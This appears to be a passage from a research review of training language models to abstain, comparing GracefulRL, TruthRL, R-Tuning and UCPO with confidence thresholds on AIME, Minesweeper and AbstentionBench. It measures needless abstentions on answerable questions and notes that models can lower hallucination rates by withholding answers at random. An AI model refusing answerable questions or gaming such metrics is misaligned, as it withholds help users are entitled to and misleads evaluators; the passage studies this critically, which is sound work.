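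Arora and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to solve mathematics problems at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction in the prompt. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the larger model made errors 79.1% of the time at the least cautious setting and 8.9% at the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If it attempted every problem at the least cautious setting, its success rate fell from about 21% to about 18%, so about a third of the answers it still gave at the most cautious setting were wrong. At that setting, a model that followed the reward exactly would answer only when it was at least 80% likely to be right.

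Caution can also help a model succeed more often. In Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game, a fallback reward of 0.5 raised the win rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. Arora and colleagues suspect that careful play leads to positions from which the game is easier to win. The version trained without a fallback reward made more of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its only remaining chance of a reward.

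### Counting needless abstentions

A program that answers every question with "I don't know" gets a perfect score on a test of only unanswerable questions. A fair test therefore has to include answerable questions and count how often a system abstains when it could have answered correctly.

Common summary scores don't measure well whether a model abstains when it should. As Zhang and colleagues point out, overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, while the hallucination rate counts it as a right one. A model can therefore lower its hallucination rate by withholding answers at random, without getting better at deciding when to answer.

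The F₁ score combines the share of abstentions that were appropriate with the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. On AbstentionBench, Arora and colleagues report that their model's average F₁ rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of unanswerable questions, because a program that always abstains scores 0.67 on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

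Liang and colleagues report how often a model says "I don't know" to answerable questions. This is useful, but it counts an abstention as a failure even if the model would otherwise have given a wrong answer. An abstention is only truly needless if the model would have been right. One way to estimate how often that happens is to compare the model with a version that answers nearly everything, and divide the right answers lost by the abstentions added. Three of the studies above allow this:

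| Model and questions | Needless share of abstentions | Share if it had abstained at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 9% | 22% |
| Abstain-R1, answerable part of Abstain-Test | 52% | 68% |
| GracefulRL, 4 billion parameters, AIME | 4% | 21% |

These are rough calculations from the published percentages. The Abstain-R1 figure is the least certain because it compares two separately trained models. All three did better than random abstention, but about half of Abstain-R1's extra abstentions on answerable questions apparently replaced a right answer. GPT-5-mini's 63.2% abstention rate makes its record look much worse than it is, since it would have got most of the questions it declined to answer wrong.

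### Better answers or better decisions

Training a language model to abstain can help mostly by improving its answers, as it can with image classifiers. Zhang and colleagues found this for TruthRL, which picked out wrong answers no better than a strong confidence threshold did.

Two other methods did worse than such a threshold. R-Tuning, which trains a model on examples of "I don't know", had an average error rate of 29.0% on the questions it answered. The original model had an error rate of 23.6% when it answered the same share of questions using a threshold based on semantic entropy. UCPO, a reinforcement learning method, had an error rate of 32.0%, compared with 24.6% for the original model with the threshold. These results are not a good reason to replace an adjustable threshold with either method.

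Training purely for accuracy before adding the threshold lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons. It often made the model's own confidence signals less informative, but refitting a confidence measure after training largely avoided this problem.

Adjusting TruthRL's reward for abstaining gave little control over its coverage, the share of questions it answers. For one model and question set that Zhang and colleagues tested, raising the reward from −0.5 to 0.5 increased coverage from 19.5% to 23.2%, when it should have reduced it. GracefulRL's five levels of caution suggest that abstention training can give more control. But in mathematics, Arora and colleagues mainly compared GracefulRL with a model trained to state calibrated confidence. A stricter comparison would use a model trained only for accuracy that abstains when its confidence falls below a fitted threshold.

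The critique is limited to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and to questions that have reference answers. It therefore addresses cases where a model doesn't know the answer, not cases where the question omits information needed to answer it. A version of Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions almost never abstained on them. A confidence threshold might have caught some of its errors, but a model that fills in a missing number without saying so may assign high confidence to the result.
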